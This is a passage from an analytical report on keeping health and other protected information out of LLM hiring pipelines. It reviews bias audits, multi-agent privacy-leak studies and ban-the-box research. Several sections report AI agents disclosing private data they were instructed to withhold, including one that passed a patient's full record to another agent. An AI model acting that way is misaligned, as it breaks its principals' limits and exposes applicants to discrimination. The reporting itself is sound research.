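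Over about 102,000 samples, all five models most often picked the candidate who had answered no to the disability question. Llama 3.2 and Mistral picked the candidate who had said nothing more often than the one who had disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini picked the silent candidate least often. One explanation generated by Mistral was that the "no" suggested someone who had "built a career without needing accommodations".

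The experiment shows the direction of the preference much better than its size. The candidates were otherwise identical and the model could not declare a tie, so even a slight preference could decide the choice every time. All five models were also small. Still, the result is awkward for any employer that treats "prefer not to say" as a neutral answer.

Even a perfectly rational reader would learn something from an applicant's decision not to answer a question about disability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a disability, and 30 of them say so, 60 decline to answer and 10 say no. Of the other 900, 810 say no and 90 decline. Then 60 of the 150 people who declined have a disability, or 40 percent, compared with 10 percent of all applicants. The reader could infer more if fewer people without a disability declined. If only 15 of the 900 had declined, the figure would be 80 percent.

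An optional question asked before the gate can therefore defeat the barrier if the agent that ranks applicants sees the answers. The dispatcher applicant could disclose her epilepsy, stay silent and attract suspicion, or lie. Her right to decline doesn't protect her, because she can't control what other applicants answer.

Applicants may still get the voluntary affirmative action form before an offer, so the company has to keep it out of the ranking. It must withhold the whole field for every applicant, including whether they answered. If it deleted only the "yes" answers, a blank would mean yes. When the field is missing from every file, the screening agent reads the same text whatever an applicant answered, so the answer cannot affect the score.

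### Stated disability across 29 models

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering 29 models and 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. The models did not have to infer these protected attributes, so the study measures how they use them.

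Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates who also differed in education, experience and skills, which let the researchers compare the effect of a disability with that of, for example, a year of schooling. On average, the 20 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical ones. They chose women 13 percent more often than men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. An extra year of education increased how often a candidate was chosen by about 13 percent. The disability effect varied between models, and some favored disabled candidates, so an employer can't assume that the average applies to the model it uses.

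Human employers appear to be much harsher on disabled applicants than the models are. Wang and colleagues compared their results with a review of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. Disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses. Another study they cite, in which applicants disclosed a disability, found 26 percent fewer. The comparison is rough, since those employers decided whether to respond to an application while the models chose between two résumés, but the difference is large.

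Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models with their raw versions, and report that post-training made the disability penalty 152 percent larger. But the raw models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to nearly everything, raising the weight they put on each qualification by 235 to 352 percent. By the paper's coefficients, having a disability was equivalent to having 4.4 fewer months of work experience in the raw models and 2.6 fewer months after post-training. So the penalty grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to qualifications, while the advantages for women and Black candidates grew on both measures.

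The penalty was larger when a résumé had no work experience. Among post-trained models, it was about 11 percent without experience and 7 percent with it. The experience section also described general skills, so removing it left the models with much less information. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who knows little about a person relies on beliefs about their group. An empty work history is a much bigger omission than an eleven-month gap, but the result suggests that redacting evidence of ability while leaving a sign of disability in the file could make that sign count for more.

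A stated disability also changes how models write about people. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. When the candidate was disabled, 99.7 percent of the conversations contained at least one of eight harmful patterns, such as doubting the person's independence or calling them inspiring because of the disability. Widely used safety filters flagged none of this content. The study did not measure who got the job, but agents in a pipeline write each other notes much like these conversations.

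### Names, hobbies and wording

In many recent audits, names alone have only small effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name effect in four models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, none of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and the largest gap in favor of Black names was 3 points.

A résumé without a name can still reveal the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. They asked models to identify the group and scored the answers with F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when every answer is right. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911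 and 0.980 for gender.

The clues to ethnicity were mostly in the languages, and Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score dropped to 0.130 when the researchers removed them. The clues to gender were spread over several lines. The model's gender score was 0.474 with only languages visible, and it rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Deleting the most revealing line would therefore have hidden ethnicity quite well but gender hardly at all. Health is probably more like gender, because few résumé entries reveal an illness outright but several weak clues can add up.

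Tan and colleagues chose the cues to be recognizable, and 32 human volunteers also recovered both traits almost perfectly, so the traits are presumably harder to infer from real résumés. The cues also affected decisions: when 18 models compared each résumé with a version that had no extra section, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Résumés with cues typical of Chinese and white men did well, and those with Indian and Malay cues tended to do worst. Asking the models for a short explanation first did not reliably narrow the gap, and slightly widened it on average.

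In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3 percent higher for the men's versions.

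Keita and colleagues then varied the masculine wording separately from the male name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, with four of the models in two recruiter roles. The wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, and the name, title and pronouns raised it in four. An employer that deleted the names and pronouns would have left much of the gap in place, because the gap also came from adjectives that most people would not think of as personal data.

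They also checked whether four models could identify the ethnic group each version was meant to signal. The models did so at least 98.5 percent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8 percent of the time for white ones, where they mostly answered that they could not tell. Even so, differences in pay between ethnic groups were less consistent than the gender gap. An audit therefore has to measure both whether a model can infer a trait and whether it acts on it.

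### Education and other mixed signals

Education is a harder proxy to handle than hobbies because it is more relevant to whether someone can do a job. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) swapped the college names on real résumés between Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known ones. Across 12 models from 2023 and 2024, college effects were more common than effects of names that signalled race or gender. In the Llama family, the share of occupations with a college effect rose from 20 to 40 percent between versions 3 and 3.1, although the effects of names had almost disappeared. GPT-4o barely distinguished Ivy League graduates from those of women's or historically Black colleges.

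A model can also weigh the same qualification differently depending on who holds it. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model scored freelancers nearly 0.10 points lower if they had only a bachelor's degree instead of a master's, and another 0.011 lower if they also had an Arabic-sounding name. This extra penalty is tiny, but a test that changed only the degree or only the name would have missed it.

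Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable influences. They used U.S. population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and home states occur together about as often as they do in real life. They then divided the total effect of gender or race on a model's score into three parts:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through name and address + direct effect

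The direct effect is what the other two parts don't explain. It should be close to zero when a résumé does not state the trait, but it was statistically significant in 49 of 80 such tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait and used it. However, a model can respond only to the text it is given, and the analysis sorted variables with many values into broad groups. If it grouped names this way, some of the "direct" effect could come from differences between names within a group.

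In 6 of the 120 tests, counting those that used résumés with photographs, the direct and indirect effects canceled each other out, so a conventional audit would have found no gap.

The method requires someone to decide which column each item belongs in. Yu and colleagues count years of experience as a qualification, which is reasonable for an audit of race or gender. In an audit of health, experience would belong in both columns, because illness can keep people out of work.

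### The missing tests on health

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives models matched résumés with and without an employment gap and checks whether the models infer an illness. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, write that disability can still be inferred through proxies when it isn't stated, but they rely on earlier literature and did not test this. The claim is plausible, given how easily models recover gender and ethnicity, but nobody knows how often a model would guess correctly from an ordinary résumé.

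*BiasLab* (2026), the closest work on employment gaps, measured opinions and found that ten models all leaned toward the statement that candidates with a gap perform as well as those without one. This is mildly encouraging, but a model can favor that general statement and still score a particular résumé lower because of a gap.

Models can guess people's health conditions when the clues are strong. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the first guess about someone's past or current mental health conditions was right in 95 percent of the 234 conversations where a model made one. Those people were already talking about their mental health, though, so the figure is weak evidence about job applications. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used subtler clues in routine messages about travel and meals. A request for less salt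 could suggest high blood pressure, and a request for a small fridge for medication could suggest diabetes. An applicant who arranges an interview trip by email might easily reveal details like these.

Existing tests of writing style and speech concern traits other than health. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests how a model scores confident and hedged answers to the same interview questions. The same design would work for health, for example with answers written by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compares scores for anonymized interview transcripts from India and the UK. Tan and colleagues report that the Indian transcripts scored lower and that the difference was linked to features of the language. The candidates were different people who gave different answers, so this was not a matched audit,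 but it suggests that a transcript still contains a lot of information about the candidate after names are removed.

The evidence on test behavior is little more than an allegation. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) mentions a complaint against Aon, which sells hiring tests. According to the complaint, Aon's personality test and automated video interview can unfairly screen out people with disabilities. The tools could do this without inferring anything about health if a disability changes how someone answers or appears on camera.

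A researcher could easily test what the model infers from the employment gap by preparing versions of the dispatcher's résumé with no gap, with an unexplained gap, and with gaps that she attributes to medical treatment, travel or caring for a relative. If the résumé with the unexplained gap scored about as badly as the medical one and clearly worse than the others, the model would probably be assuming illness. A separate run could ask the model for the most likely reason for the gap, to see whether it guesses illness when asked.

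### When a proxy is also evidence of ability

Suppose the dispatcher applicant spent two years at the epilepsy charity coordinating volunteer drivers, which is almost the job she is applying for. The company can remove the entry, limit how much it counts, or leave it in and accept the leak.

Suppose the screening agent gives her 72 points with the entry and 64 without it, and the cutoff is 70. Removing the entry hides the clue to her health, but she loses the job because of a rule meant to protect her. The company also loses a good dispatcher. Tan and colleagues point out a similar problem with "Robotics Club", one of their cues for male candidates, since a recruiter could reasonably take it as a sign of technical interest.

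If the company leaves the entry in, she passes, but her score of 72 could already include a penalty for the word "epilepsy". A third copy that reads only "a charity" might score 76, which would mean that the word lowered her score by four points while the experience raised it by twelve. If the company tested the entry only as a whole, it would miss this penalty and may conclude that the entry did her no harm. Noninterference would not forbid the penalty either.

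The third copy also suggests the best remedy here, which is to give the agent only the version that says "a charity". That version keeps the experience and drops most of the clue. This works whenever the skill and the clue are in different words, and it loses much less useful information than deleting the entry.

It doesn't work for the eleven-month gap, because the dates that reveal the gap also show how recent her experience is. The company could instead limit how much the gap counts. An ordinary program would remove the dates before the agent sees the résumé, calculate the time since her last relevant job, and deduct at most a fixed number of points from the agent's score.

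In the earlier example, 40 of the 130 applicants with a gap had the health condition. Suppose their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are unrelated to the gap. A 10-point deduction would push about 13 people below the cutoff, 4 of them with the condition. A 2-point deduction would push two or three below it, probably one of them with the condition. The cap reduces the number of people harmed but doesn't remove the bias, because people with the condition are still about 31 percent of those pushed below the cutoff and only 10 percent of all applicants. And if a long break does make dispatchers worse at the job, a low cap will let some weaker candidates through. No study seems to have tried a cap like this on a language model.

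Accepting the leak makes sense only when the detail reveals little about health and is highly relevant to the job, and the company should have evidence of that relevance. Its own records might show whether dispatchers who return after a long break make more mistakes. The company may also need that evidence if a rejected applicant argues that the gap rule screened her out because of a disability.

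Details with no bearing on the job are easy to handle because the company can remove them from every file. In the comparisons by Tan and colleagues, having a section on languages and hobbies moved a résumé's win rate an average of about 10 percentage points away from 50%. That was more than the difference between the ethnic and gender groups that did best and worst.

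## Measured leaks between agents, memories and tools

Even when the application is perfectly redacted, information about the applicant's epilepsy can still reach the screening agent through another agent's message, a shared log, a web search or a note about earlier applicants. Several 2026 studies measured how often private information leaks through these routes. Most counted private facts that appeared where they should not have, and few checked whether those facts changed a decision.

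### Messages, logs and summaries

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with private fields and a list of the ones it needed. Any other private field that appeared in a message, shared memory or the final answer counted as a leak. When agents worked in teams, private fields leaked into the final answer in 27.2 percent of runs, into shared memory in 46.7 percent, and into messages between agents in 68.8 percent.

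Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in final answers, which occurred in 43.2 percent of runs when a single agent did the whole task. But in 41.7 percent of team runs the only leaks were internal, so an auditor who read just the final answers would miss them. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

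Under this strict definition, a disclosure is a leak even if both agents belong to the same company and nobody misuses the data. The definition suits a hiring barrier, which also restricts who inside the company may know what. The five models date from 2024, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current models.

Leaks through a shared log are easy to overlook. If the accommodations handler writes "neurologist's letter received" in a log that every agent loads, the screening agent gets medical information it shouldn't have. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a program that replaces private values with placeholders before they enter an agent's running record. Four models completed 89.5 to 100 percent of 200 test tasks when the placeholders kept the shape of the original, such as a file path's ending, but 2.5 percent with generic redaction.

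Xia and Park wanted to keep file paths and passwords from external model providers, and they did not test medical data. They point out that a placeholder's name can reveal what it hides. SPA's descriptions of stored results have the same problem.

Summaries can pass on information that a filter misses. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran pairs of online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering. Even when a standard detector rated the summary as safe, agents in the hostile discussions wrote more toxic replies than agents in the constructive ones. Some of this effect may have come from the message rather than the summary. But removing hostile text before it was summarized greatly reduced the effect, while cleaning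 the finished summary could leave it in place.

The medical equivalent might be a summary that reads "strong candidate, but confirm she can cover night shifts before committing". A filter that searches for medical terms would not flag it, so the company should keep the doctor's letter from the agent that writes the summary.

### How much a chain of agents can leak

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model a pipeline as a chain of n agents. Agent i receives the previous agent's output and some public inputs, holds private information Sᵢ, and produces an output Oᵢ. The model assumes that the agents' private pieces are independent of each other, and that later agents learn about them only through the outputs. If each output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's own private information, they prove that the final output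 satisfies:

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ (2ⁿ − 1) ε

For five agents at 0.01 bits each, the limit is 31 × 0.01 = 0.31 bits. The first agent's 0.01 bits count sixteen times, the second's eight times, and so on down to once for the last. Asif and Amiri conclude that chains amplify leaks and that early agents need the strictest control.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the data-processing inequality, under which processing alone cannot add information about a source. If the first agent's message carries 0.01 bits about its private file, and no later agent has another source for that file, the final output cannot carry more than 0.01 bits about it. Total leakage can grow only because other agents leak their own private information.

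Those leaks add up to much less than 0.31 bits. Under the same assumptions, the total can be split into the last agent's own leak and everything that came before:

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) ≤ ε + I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The inequality holds because the last agent only processes what it received about the earlier secrets. Repeating this step for each agent back to the first gives a limit of nε, or 0.05 bits for five agents. The published proof works forward from the first agent and counts the early leaks again at every step. Its bound is correct but about six times larger than necessary, so it is neither evidence of amplification nor a reason to guard early agents more strictly than late ones.

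Asif and Amiri also ran chains of two to five small open-weight models. On medical exam questions, the average estimated leak per agent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. An adversary who saw the agents' outputs guessed the private information correctly 58 percent of the time with two agents and 79 percent with five. Both figures rose even though the fourth agent was meant to filter out private information and the fifth to check compliance.

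These results show a real problem, but a different one from the one the theorem describes. The theorem assumes a fixed leak from each agent and gives an upper limit on the total leak in the final output. The experiment measured the average leak per agent and found that it was higher in longer chains. The private information in the experiment was technical, such as hidden prompts and routing settings, rather than personal data such as health records.

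Penalizing leaks during training lowered the average to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. The share of correct answers fell by 6 percentage points in both cases. An employer could use this method only on models it can train.

### A secret in two parts

Two pieces of information can each be harmless alone but reveal private information together. Suppose the accommodations handler tosses a coin for each applicant. After heads, it assigns blue to applicants with a health condition and green to everyone else. After tails, it swaps the colors. It writes only the color in the shared log. If the offer agent later receives the list of coin tosses, it can combine that list with the log to tell who has a health condition.

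In the earlier example, 10 percent of applicants had the condition. Because the coin is fair, the share is also 10 percent among applicants marked blue and among those marked green. The list of tosses alone gives no information about the condition either. But an agent with both the color and the toss knows exactly who has the condition. Together they carry all 0.469 bits of information about it, although each carries 0 bits alone.

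The data-processing inequality still holds, because the pair already contained the fact before the offer agent combined its parts. But an assumption behind both limits for chains fails, because the color depends on the coin toss. The toss is supposed to be the offer agent's private information, yet it has entered the chain before that agent acts. If the company tested each agent separately, it would measure a leak of zero for each and calculate a total of zero.

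Reference codes are a more realistic example than coin tosses. The log might list the applicant's appointment under clinic code 7, while a billing list that the offer agent can read identifies code 7 as neurology. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies a similar problem in web searches. In one of its examples, an agent searches for a named health company's patient satisfaction rate and then for benchmarks for a rate of 87 percent. Someone who sees both searches can infer that the company's private figure is 87 percent.

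Evidence is mixed on how often secrets can be reconstructed from agents' harmless answers. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites earlier work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary reconstructed private facts by combining several agents' answers. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31 to 39 percent of these reconstructions. But when Ogundoyin and Ikram pooled what two agents had seen during ordinary tasks, they confirmed no reconstruction in 172,949 pairs. Their tasks came from *AgentLeak*, where each secret is a whole value in one field, and the agents mostly copied it. A company should probably deal with plain copying first, then check its codes and lookup lists for secrets that someone could reassemble.

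### How the wiring changes who finds out

The same October 2026 study ran 485 tasks with the agents connected in six ways. It began with two agents and then added others that had no permission to see the private value. The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. With every kind of wiring, a private value leaked somewhere in 61 to 63 percent of tasks. What changed was how often it reached one of the added agents, even with no attacker involved:

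| Wiring | Agents | Tasks in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 2 | 0% (there are no added agents) |
| One coordinator with six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

The number of agents made little difference when all of them were connected. The ranking of the arrangements also changed with the software. On AutoGen, another framework, the hierarchy leaked to added agents in 24.7 percent of tasks, less than the fully connected groups. Rates also varied by model. On LangGraph, the rate across the larger arrangements was 9 to 12 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57 to 66 percent for GPT-5-mini. A company therefore has to test the pipeline it runs, because it can't judge its risk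 from a diagram of its agents.

One likely reason for the difference between the frameworks is how they pass information. AutoGen agents send each other messages, so a value travels further only if each agent repeats it. In the hierarchy, the value reached an added agent in 34 percent of runs when at least one added agent was directly connected to the agent that first read it, but in 2.8 percent when none was. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and the corresponding rates were 56 and 60 percent. Placing an intermediary between the medical agent and the screening agent may therefore achieve nothing if all three share one state.

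Leakage also depended on the kind of information. In the hierarchy, Gemini 3.7 Flash never passed Social Security numbers or birth dates to an added agent, but it passed on internal notes in 36 percent of cases and criminal history in 64 percent. This is a problem for California's rule on criminal records, because a model that protects obvious identifiers may still reveal a conviction.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran something close to a test of noninterference. They took 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the private value, which no agent disclosed. They then used a classifier to tell the two runs apart from features such as the number of tool calls. It was right 56.6 percent of the time at the fifth turn and 50 percent, no better than chance, at the twentieth. The researchers always generated the same member of each pair first, and they attribute the small signal to how they built the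 pairs. The result is mildly reassuring about hidden influence, but the test did not compare scores or decisions.

### Redaction for each recipient

To reduce these leaks, Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a program that checks what agents write before anyone else receives it. It looks for private values and, when it can identify the recipient, checks whether that recipient may have each one. It then disguises or removes the values the recipient may not have. Without redaction, 96.7 percent of the values that needed protection stayed readable. RECONS lowered this to 29.25 percent, and redacting every detected value for everyone lowered it to about the same level, 28.3 percent. But RECONS kept 94.1 percent of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 percent for blanket redaction.

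The evidence for an advantage over blanket redaction comes from only 303 permitted disclosures in 10 tasks. The paper also reports that none of them survived when nothing was redacted, which looks like a mistake. A simpler version that used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient left 29.81 percent readable and kept every permitted disclosure. In this test, most of the benefit came from knowing which fields a task allows. Checking the recipient should matter more in hiring, where the accommodations handler may read the doctor's letter and the screening agent may not, but the benchmark contained few such cases.

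In 95.5 percent of the remaining leaks, the program had failed to detect the private value. It did worst on information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as diagnoses, and left 55.7 percent of it readable. A medical barrier built this way would probably leak much more than the overall figure.

### Agents that volunteer information

Agents also disclose private facts to explain themselves. In *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of 135 agents revealed an employee's private preference about a colleague despite instructions not to disclose personal information, usually to explain why they couldn't take a particular task. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 of these agents and found that something procedural, such as an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question, had prompted every disclosure.

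Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that direct questions were the main trigger for leaks. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, the private value leaked in 25.9 percent of those turns, compared with at most 2.7 percent for any other kind of turn. If the screening agent asks the accommodations handler whether the applicant had extra time for medical reasons, a helpful answer would breach the barrier. The company can avoid this by giving the screening agent no way to question the handler.

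Newer models and targeted training don't remove the problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental on the user's behalf. Training 8-billion-parameter models against a simulated opponent cut leakage per response by 31 to 44 percentage points, a large improvement that doesn't guarantee any one applicant's information will stay private.

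Web tools give an agent more ways to overshare. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shopping on Amazon and eBay for users whose messages mixed relevant and irrelevant personal details. A user looking for glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. Over 1,080 runs, agents revealed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through the text they typed. Telling agents not to overshare did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 percent.

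The same approach suits the background agent, which needs the applicant's name and former employers but nothing about her health. If its input mentioned her epilepsy, it might search for her name together with the word "seizure", which would reveal the condition to the search provider and probably return more about it. A search for her name alone could still return a fundraising page for the epilepsy charity, so the company has to redact search results before they reach the agent, or limit the agent to a fixed set of sources such as license registers.

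### Memory of past applicants

Hiring assistants are more useful if they learn from earlier cases. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests assistants that infer a recruiter's priorities across several projects, including which requirement the recruiter relaxed after candidates turned down an approach. An assistant that can infer these priorities could also learn from medical results.

Suppose the company offers jobs to all 1,000 applicants in the earlier group, of whom 100 have a health condition and 130 have a year-long résumé gap. After the medical examinations, it withdraws half of the offers made to people with the condition. Those 50 withdrawals include 20 of the 130 offers to people with a gap (15 percent) and 30 of the 870 offers to everyone else (3 percent). A memory that records only whether each person started work would show that people with gaps fail to start more than four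 times as often as others. The screening agent might then mark down the dispatcher applicant for her gap because of other people's medical results.

No agent opened the applicant's medical file early, and her score would be the same whatever the file contained, so a paired test that changed only her own record would miss the leak. To detect it, the test has to treat past applicants' medical records as protected information too, change those records, rebuild the memory and score her again.

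Deleting names from the memory would not help, because the agent has learned a pattern rather than a fact about one person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example from science, in which an agent learns one researcher's preferred methods, saves them in a shared playbook, and later reveals that person's unpublished work to a colleague. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) examines how bias carries over in the same way.

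Some leaks through memory are simpler to fix. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study that traced leaks between users to a memory search returning other people's entries. Storing each applicant's notes separately would prevent this, but would not remove patterns an agent had already learned from many applicants.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that saving information to shared memory must never widen its permitted uses. Under this rule, the screening agent still couldn't use a lesson drawn from medical results. The easiest way to comply is to keep everything after the job offer out of that agent's memory, so that it never learns who started work. But then it also couldn't learn how well the people it recommended did the job.

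### What a check on tool calls can stop

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested label tracking against people trying to extract private data from an agent. Their system, FlowSeal, labels records by source and checks every call that writes or shares data. Across eight kinds of attack, 0 to 3.3 percent of private items leaked. Under three new attacks, an agent with a detailed consent procedure in its prompt leaked 44 to 76 percent.

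FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defenses. It still relies on a model for one step, judging whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. That model does not see the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't easily manipulate it into a wrong answer, but it could miss a subtle hint.

Nobody seems to have tested such a check on a hiring pipeline. For the dispatcher job, it would stop some of the leaks on each route and miss others:

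| Route | What the check can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the screening agent | Anything with a medical label | A medical fact that arrived without a label, as in a cover letter |
| Shared log | An agent writing labeled text to the log | Text that the framework copies to every agent by itself |
| Summary | A summary that inherited the medical label | A hint in a summary that someone cleared for release |
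| Web search | A query that contains labeled data | Health information on a public page |
| Two-part secret | Combining the parts, if either has a medical label | Codes and lookup lists that nobody labeled |
| Memory of past applicants | Loading labeled medical results | Patterns in unlabeled records, such as who never started work |

Shared state may be the most serious gap, because agents can read it without making a tool call. To close it, the company would have to run the screening agent separately, with its own state and memory, and pass it information only through a tool that the program checks.

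## Field studies of people from whom information was withheld

An information barrier that leaks nothing can still hurt the people it is meant to protect, because decision-makers who can't see a fact may guess at it. The best evidence of this comes from human institutions, which have hidden information from employers, juries and forensic examiners for decades.

### Delaying the criminal-record question

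Many American job applications have a checkbox for people who have been convicted of a crime. "Ban the box" laws remove it and make employers wait before asking about convictions. New Jersey's law let employers check records after the first interview, and New York City's let them check only after a conditional offer, so both are staged barriers. Supporters hoped that an employer who had already met someone would find it harder to reject them over an old conviction.

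Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested both laws by sending nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications to chain restaurants, shops and similar employers before and after each law took effect in 2015. The applicants were all men aged about 21 or 22. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and a random half of all applicants had a minor felony conviction. Agan and Starr recorded whether the employer called or emailed back.

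Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, gives the callback rates at employers that had the box and then removed it:

| Applicant's name | Before, with a record | Before, without a record | After, record hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

The published version of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018) reports that white applicants' advantage in callbacks grew from 7 percent to 43 percent after employers removed the question about criminal records from job applications. Employers then treated white applicants as if none had a record, while Black applicants without a record did worse than before.

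The table gives a rough idea of what employers were assuming. If they treated each Black applicant as having a probability p of a conviction, then:

10.3 = 8.0p + 13.4(1 − p), so p ≈ 57 percent

For white applicants, the same calculation gives a probability below zero. Agan and Starr cite survey data that put the real conviction rates at 29.4 percent for young Black men without a college degree and 24.7 percent for white men. Callbacks also vary with the season, so the 57 percent figure is rough, but it is far above the real rate.

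The employers also seem to have guessed from the wrong information. In the same survey, 43 percent of young men with a GED (a high school equivalency certificate) had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with an ordinary diploma. This difference is much bigger than the one between Black and white men, but removing the box did not make employers put significantly more weight on the GED. A one-year employment gap had no significant effect either, although the estimated penalty of about 2.5 percentage points was in the direction expected if employers were guessing. The experiment was too small to settle whether employers read more into a gap when they couldn't see the record.

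Agan and Starr used stores whose forms had never asked about convictions as a comparison group, to separate the effect of the laws from seasonal changes. In the working paper's raw figures, white applicants' advantage grew by 3.2 percentage points at the stores that removed the box and shrank by about half a point at the others, so the estimated effect is 3.7 points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is plausible over a few months. Most p-values were between 0.04 and 0.06, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

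The laws still helped Black applicants who had a record, whose callback rate rose from 8.0 to 10.3 percent. Whether Black men gained or lost overall depends on how many have a record. With the real conviction rates, the average callback rate in the table falls from 11.8 to 10.3 percent for Black men and rises from 12.8 to 14.8 percent for white men. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, objects that this kind of extrapolation assumes that every employer behaves like the 37 percent of stores that had the box, and that callbacks turn directly into jobs. People with records may mostly apply to employers that never asked about them.

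### Did the guessing cost people jobs?

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied employment itself, using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. After adoption, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. It fell by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men, though that estimate is less certain.

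They argue that even a delay leads to guessing because interviews cost money. An employer who expects to reject anyone with a record doesn't want to find out about it only after the interview. Skipping whole groups is cheaper, as long as there are plenty of other applicants. In line with this, the losses were larger when national unemployment was high, and smaller for Black men in places where they made up more of the population.

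Later work has made the employment result much less secure. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), corrected errors in the list of laws and got a similar estimate from the same survey. But they could not detect any effect in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample. The two surveys' estimates differed by more than chance would explain, and they did not find a convincing reason for the difference.

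Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the data to 2019 and found no systematic effect on men of any race without a four-year degree. For young Black men, employment fell by three to four percentage points under the laws up to 2014 and rose by about two afterwards. The early drop came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Few young Black men would have been applying for those jobs, so it is hard to see how the laws could have reduced their employment so much. A tighter labor market after 2014 could explain the change, but Kaestner and Wang also think the early result may have been spurious.

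The callback experiment is good evidence that employers guess at the information withheld from them, at least at the first stage of hiring and in the kinds of stores it covered. It is much less clear that this guessing lowered Black men's employment nationwide.

The laws don't seem to have done much for people with records either. Rose linked court and earnings records for about 300,000 people in Washington State and found that Seattle's 2013 law had a negligible effect on their employment and earnings. Employers could still reject them after the later check, and many of them may already have been avoiding employers who cared about records.

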